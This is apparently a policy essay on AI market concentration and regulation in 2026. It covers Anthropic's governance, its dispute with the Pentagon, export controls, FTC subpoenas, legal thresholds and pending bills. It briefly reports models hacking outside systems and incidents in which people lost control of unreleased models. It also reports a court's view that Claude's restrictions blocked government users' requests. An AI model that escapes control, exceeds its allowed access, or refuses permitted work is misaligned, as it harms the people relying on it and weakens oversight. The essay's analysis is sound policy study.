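Regulators learn a lot by comparing firms. The water regulator in England and Wales uses the costs of the most efficient companies to judge the others, and when two water companies want to merge, the competition authorities consider the loss of a comparison. If nine of ten frontier developers reported a certain kind of failure, a regulator could notice that the tenth didn't, but if there were only two developers and one reported it, the regulator could not tell whether the other was safer or less honest.

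The developers already control most of the evidence. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate (ARI 2026). They complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which people lost control of unreleased models, and that lawmakers had no meaningful insight into what those models could do. They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Basu reports that, on the day of the accord, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

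Stock market rules require companies to disclose some information, and Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of its filing to risks. OpenAI has delayed its listing, so it doesn't yet have to make such disclosures. A developer may also know less about its own operations as AI does more of the work. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors it could lose visibility into its operations because its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research.

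#### Private control

In his Noahpinion newsletter post *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, Noah Smith worries that the owners of a few giant AI companies could control most of the economy's purchasing power and, in the extreme case, hold all the power in the world. He thinks cybersecurity could make the leaders more dominant, because defenders must buy models at least as good as the attackers'. He also acknowledges that rivals may catch up and drive profits down.

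Anthropic's voting rules leave control with very few people. According to the company's stock market filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board. On most other matters, a single share held by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes, enough to outvote all outside investors combined. Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. He considers the trust a good governance body but not a safety body.

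Anthropic presents the structure as part of its commitment to safety. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. The structure protects managers from investors who want the company to move faster. But the public has no vote either, so only the law or the loss of customers could correct a bad decision by the founders and trustees.

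#### Failures that spread

Suppose each AI supplier has a 2% chance of a serious breakdown in a given year. If one supplier serves everyone, the chance that all customers lose service is 2%. If two suppliers each serve half and break down independently, that chance falls to 0.04%. The average number of customers affected is the same either way, but a country can cope with two partial failures more easily than with one total failure.

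A developer's failure would also hurt companies that sell it computing power or build products on its models. Anthropic's legal fight with the government has exposed how closely such companies depend on one another, according to MLex's *Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation felt across broader AI industry*. Having more developers would limit this damage but raise the chance that at least one takes a dangerous step. The best number of firms therefore depends on whether outages or catastrophes are the greater worry.

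### Who had leverage in 2026

#### The Pentagon

Claude has run on the US government's classified networks since June 2024, and Anthropic describes itself as the first frontier developer to deploy models there. In February 2026 the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 4 March Anthropic received a letter confirming that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) had designated it a supply-chain risk.

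The department acted under a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude a supplier from their contracts and subcontracts to protect national security. The law covers the risk that someone may sabotage or manipulate a product to disrupt its use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion 2–1 on 25 September. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also reasoned that a dispute during a military operation overseas had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

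The courts disagree about the government's motive. In August a federal district court had found that the government's actions were retaliation and violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The appeals court held that the department excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The technology trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The ruling also complicates safety policy, because a developer could lose its military contracts over a restriction that a safety regulator wants in its model.

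By mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and announced that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). It could do this in about three months because other companies sold models good enough to replace Claude.

Rivals make it cheaper for an agency to drop a developer. If Claude is worth $100 million a year to an agency and the next-best model is worth $90 million, dropping Claude costs the agency $10 million a year. Without a rival, it costs $100 million. A second supplier may not be enough if both refuse the same work. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, so at least some staff at its rivals shared its view.

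The government's leverage as a customer shrinks as a developer grows. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full sum in the first nine months of 2026, it would have made up 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the period. The designation also affected few other buyers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

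#### Export controls and the FTC

Legal power does not shrink in this way. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which took the models offline, according to The Executive Brief's *Commerce can shut Anthropic down*. The ban probably affected all users because a developer cannot easily check every user's nationality. Fortune confirms that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the control. A developer loses more revenue from such an order as its sales grow.

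The FTC has a different kind of leverage, the power to demand documents and testimony. In October, CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios followed with *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC's chairman also co-leads the task force to which both companies report on the accord. One official can therefore offer cooperation and threaten enforcement, which helps the government but gives the companies a reason not to criticise it.

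#### Did the disputes slow Anthropic down?

OpenAI's revenue gives a rough idea of how Anthropic might have grown without the Pentagon dispute and the export control, since neither was aimed at OpenAI. The table uses the companies' reported run rates.

| Period in 2026 | Government action | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to end of May | Supply-chain designation | +147% | +31% |
| June and July | Export control on new models | +38% | +27% |
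| August and September | None new | +9% | +25% |
| October | Subpoenas to both become public | +14% | About 0% |

The supply-chain designation did no visible damage to Anthropic, which grew far faster than OpenAI in the three months after it. The dispute may even have won Anthropic customers.

According to an article on Lightsource, Claude topped Apple's ranking of free US apps on 28 February, a day after the dispute began, and the dispute helped the company's brand with consumers.

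The effect of the export control is harder to judge. Anthropic's growth slowed after June, but it outgrew OpenAI in June and July and fell behind only in August and September, when Fable 5 was on sale again. If the control were the main cause, growth should have suffered most at first and then recovered. Unpopular models and stronger competition explain the timing better, although the government's interruption of the launch could have contributed to Fable 5's mediocre adoption. The FTC investigation covers both companies, but only one stopped growing in October, so the investigation probably doesn't explain the difference by itself.

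Slower harm is still possible. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protection. Large contracts take months to negotiate, so deals lost in the summer might not affect revenue until 2027.

### Legal thresholds in a fast-growing market

Many AI laws apply their strictest rules only to large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a *frontier developer* as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Only large ones must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and only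 they face the law's civil penalties.

Market growth changes the effect of a fixed threshold. Suppose two developers each have 45% of a $10 billion market and eight others have 1.25% each.

| | Market of $10 billion | Market of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of each leader | $4.5 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Revenue of each smaller developer | $125 million | $625 million |
| Two-firm share | 90% | 90% |
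| Developers above $500 million | 2 | 10 |

The market is as concentrated as before, but five times as many developers are above the revenue threshold. A firm with revenue R that grows by a factor of G each year reaches a threshold L after ln(L/R) / ln(G) years. A firm with $20 million in revenue reaches $500 million in two years if it grows fivefold a year, and in about 12 years if it grows 30% a year.

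Among developers without a large parent company, only OpenAI had more than $500 million of revenue in 2024. Anthropic joined it in 2025, and by August 2026 Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax all had annualized revenue above that level, though the two leaders still had about nine-tenths of developers' revenue. A $500 million threshold meant to cover two or three giants would therefore soon cover many more firms. That may be good if the additional firms' models are just as capable.

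Using last year's revenue creates a different problem. If Anthropic's run rate rose smoothly during 2024, it took in roughly $340 million to $420 million that year. Had SB 53 applied in 2025, Anthropic would have been exempt from the large-developer rules all year, while its run rate rose to $9 billion. A threshold based on the latest quarter's revenue, multiplied by four, would have covered it much sooner.

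Some capable developers may never earn enough to reach a revenue threshold. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* makes this point about a federal draft from June 2026, which had similar tiers. Safe Superintelligence, the well-funded laboratory of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had no revenue and would therefore have avoided the strictest duties. Revenue thresholds can also miss open-weight developers. DeepSeek may earn as little as $500 million a year, exactly California's threshold, although customers spend far more than that on using its models. Legislators could keep the number of covered firms steady by setting the threshold at 1% of the generative AI market, or about $2 billion in August 2026, but that would exempt DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot.

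#### Compute thresholds

A threshold based on training compute applies to a developer before it earns anything and regardless of who sells the model, but it becomes cheaper to cross every year. An H100 chip performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might use a third of that in practice. Training with 10²⁶ operations would then take about 80 million chip-hours, or $160 million at $2 an hour. If the price of computing falls 30% a year, the same run will cost about $27 million after five years. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations in Anthropic's draft bill, which the European Union's AI Act also uses, costs a tenth as much to reach.

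Compute is only a rough guide to capability. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024, which by the same arithmetic is under 4% of California's threshold. Distillation can bring a model close to the frontier with much less compute than the original model needed. A model's performance in tests is the most direct trigger for stricter rules, but someone has to test the model first. Regulators could use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must submit models for testing, then use the results to decide which of those developers face stricter rules.

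#### Fines lose their force

Fixed fines also deter less as developers grow. State frontier laws cap fines at $1 million to $3 million, while the June federal draft would have allowed $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. At a run rate of $81 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. A fine of $1 million a day for a year would cost it 0.45% of its revenue, but would cost a developer with $1.6 billion in revenue about 23%. Fines set as a percentage of revenue avoid this problem. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, which for Anthropic would be about $2.4 billion.

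### Choosing tools before the outcome is known

American antitrust law does not forbid a company to grow fast or become dominant. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court distinguished firms that deliberately acquire or keep monopoly power from firms that grow through a better product, business skill or luck. Antitrust enforcement can block a merger between leading developers, or an exclusive deal with a cloud company that is also an investor and a rival, but it is much too slow to correct a lead that lasts a few months. The government sued AT&T in 1974, for example, and the break-up did not take effect until 1984.

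*Utility-style rules* are the usual approach when customers have no alternative, as with water pipes or a power grid. The regulator controls prices and requires the firm to serve everyone on fair terms. These rules would suit one developer that stayed dominant for many years, but they could protect the wrong firm if adopted too early. If a regulator had treated OpenAI as a utility in January 2025, it would have built its rules around a company that lost first place 15 months later.

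Licensing, under which a developer needs permission to train or release a model, doesn't require a single dominant firm. OpenAI publicly argued for it in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Licensing works best when there are few developers, all within reach of the law. It works badly for open-weight models from abroad, because no regulator can recall a model once anyone can download it. Authorities would have to regulate the companies that run such models, and 26 companies were offering Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash within three weeks of its release.

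A milder alternative is voluntary certification. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government-approved private bodies certify developers, who would then be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. But with only two or three clients, the certifiers would face the same pressure as auditors, and the protection would remove one of the few penalties that grow with the harm done.

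Public evaluation, in which government staff test the models, is useful whatever happens to market shares. If one firm dominates, testing gives the government its own source of information, and if many firms compete, it applies the same test to all of them. The cost rises with the number of models, so concentration makes testing cheaper but not more necessary. In October 2026, Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework that includes a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

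#### The bills before Congress

Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bills differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the government decides.

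| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards |

In July, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted uniform national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws, with duties that depended on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said the bill focused on only a handful of companies. The bill has since changed considerably and no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act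 as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, depends most on having few developers, since the government would have to place its own staff in each one. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill as a minimum standard that states can build on, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

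The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. In May 2025, 17 months before the end of October 2026, OpenAI was the largest frontier developer by revenue. Its run rate was $10 billion and Anthropic's was $3 billion. Anthropic's run rate has since grown 27-fold. Rules that name particular firms or set fixed dollar amounts could be badly out of date by the time they take effect.
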